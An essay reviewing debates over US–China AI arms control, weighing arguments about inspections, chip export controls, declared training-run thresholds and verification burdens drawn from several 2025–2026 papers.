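Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that rivals would break any agreement worth having. They say American courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also say that China trails in models and chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed the United States. Inspectors could not help much, they argue, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any visible change. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny its rivals chips, tools and expertise. The argument about inspectors needs an answer even though, according to a note at the end of the paper, Claude largely wrote the section that contains it.

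An American company that broke a treaty would have much more to fear from journalists, lawsuits and its own employees than a Chinese one would. But the Soviet record does not show that inspections are pointless. Moscow's largest known deception was its biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that had no inspectors. The INF Treaty did have inspectors, and both sides destroyed their declared missiles. The Russian missile that later led to the treaty's end appeared after inspections had stopped. This evidence is only suggestive, because a government that plans to cheat will usually refuse inspectors.

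Their alternative also depends on some of the same abilities as a treaty. They cite smuggling through Singapore as proof that chip rules can be evaded. If so, a policy of denial can be evaded too. If the United States could track chips well enough to keep them from China, it would have much of the information a treaty would need. But a government can't easily pursue both policies at once. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* doubts that Washington can persuade Beijing to help build a system of restraint while running export controls aimed at China.

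Daley examines a smaller bargain, in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance, without having to cap it. If the threshold were 10²⁶ calculations, a secret centre with 50,000 H100 chips could finish an undeclared run of that size in about two months, but it would need around 70 megawatts, as much as a small city. A centre with 5,000 chips would be much easier to hide but would take about 20 months. If better methods cut the calculations needed to a third, the smaller centre would take less than seven months, and the two governments would have to lower the threshold.

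A company can show that it ran a declared job, but showing that it ran no others is harder because it has to account for all of its chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges, though it describes verification as potentially workable. Daley worries that attempts to solve the problem will start a cycle. A government that fears spying would restrict what inspectors see, leaving more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home would use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would increase the fear of spying. He recommends equipment that reports only what the treaty requires, much as the OPCW's blinded instruments do, but he admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

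Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, reply that governments could rely on human inspectors and records. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading laboratories and have read-only access to code, messages and computing records. Chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use would help reveal hidden data centres. They argue that the loss of secrecy would be small because states can already steal much of what the laboratories know.

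Theft is slow and uncertain, though, and permanent access would give a rival far more than theft would. The plan would also do little about an army using a finished model on its own servers. Its proponents compare it to Russians and Americans counting warheads by hand at each other's bases, but those inspectors often saw only covered objects on top of a missile, because each side limited what the other could learn.

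Inspectors of any kind are useful only if both governments want the agreement. Daley accepts that a government would have no reason to warn its rivals if it expected a large lead to give it a lasting, decisive advantage. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep its lead, and they would presumably give the same advice if the government owned every laboratory.
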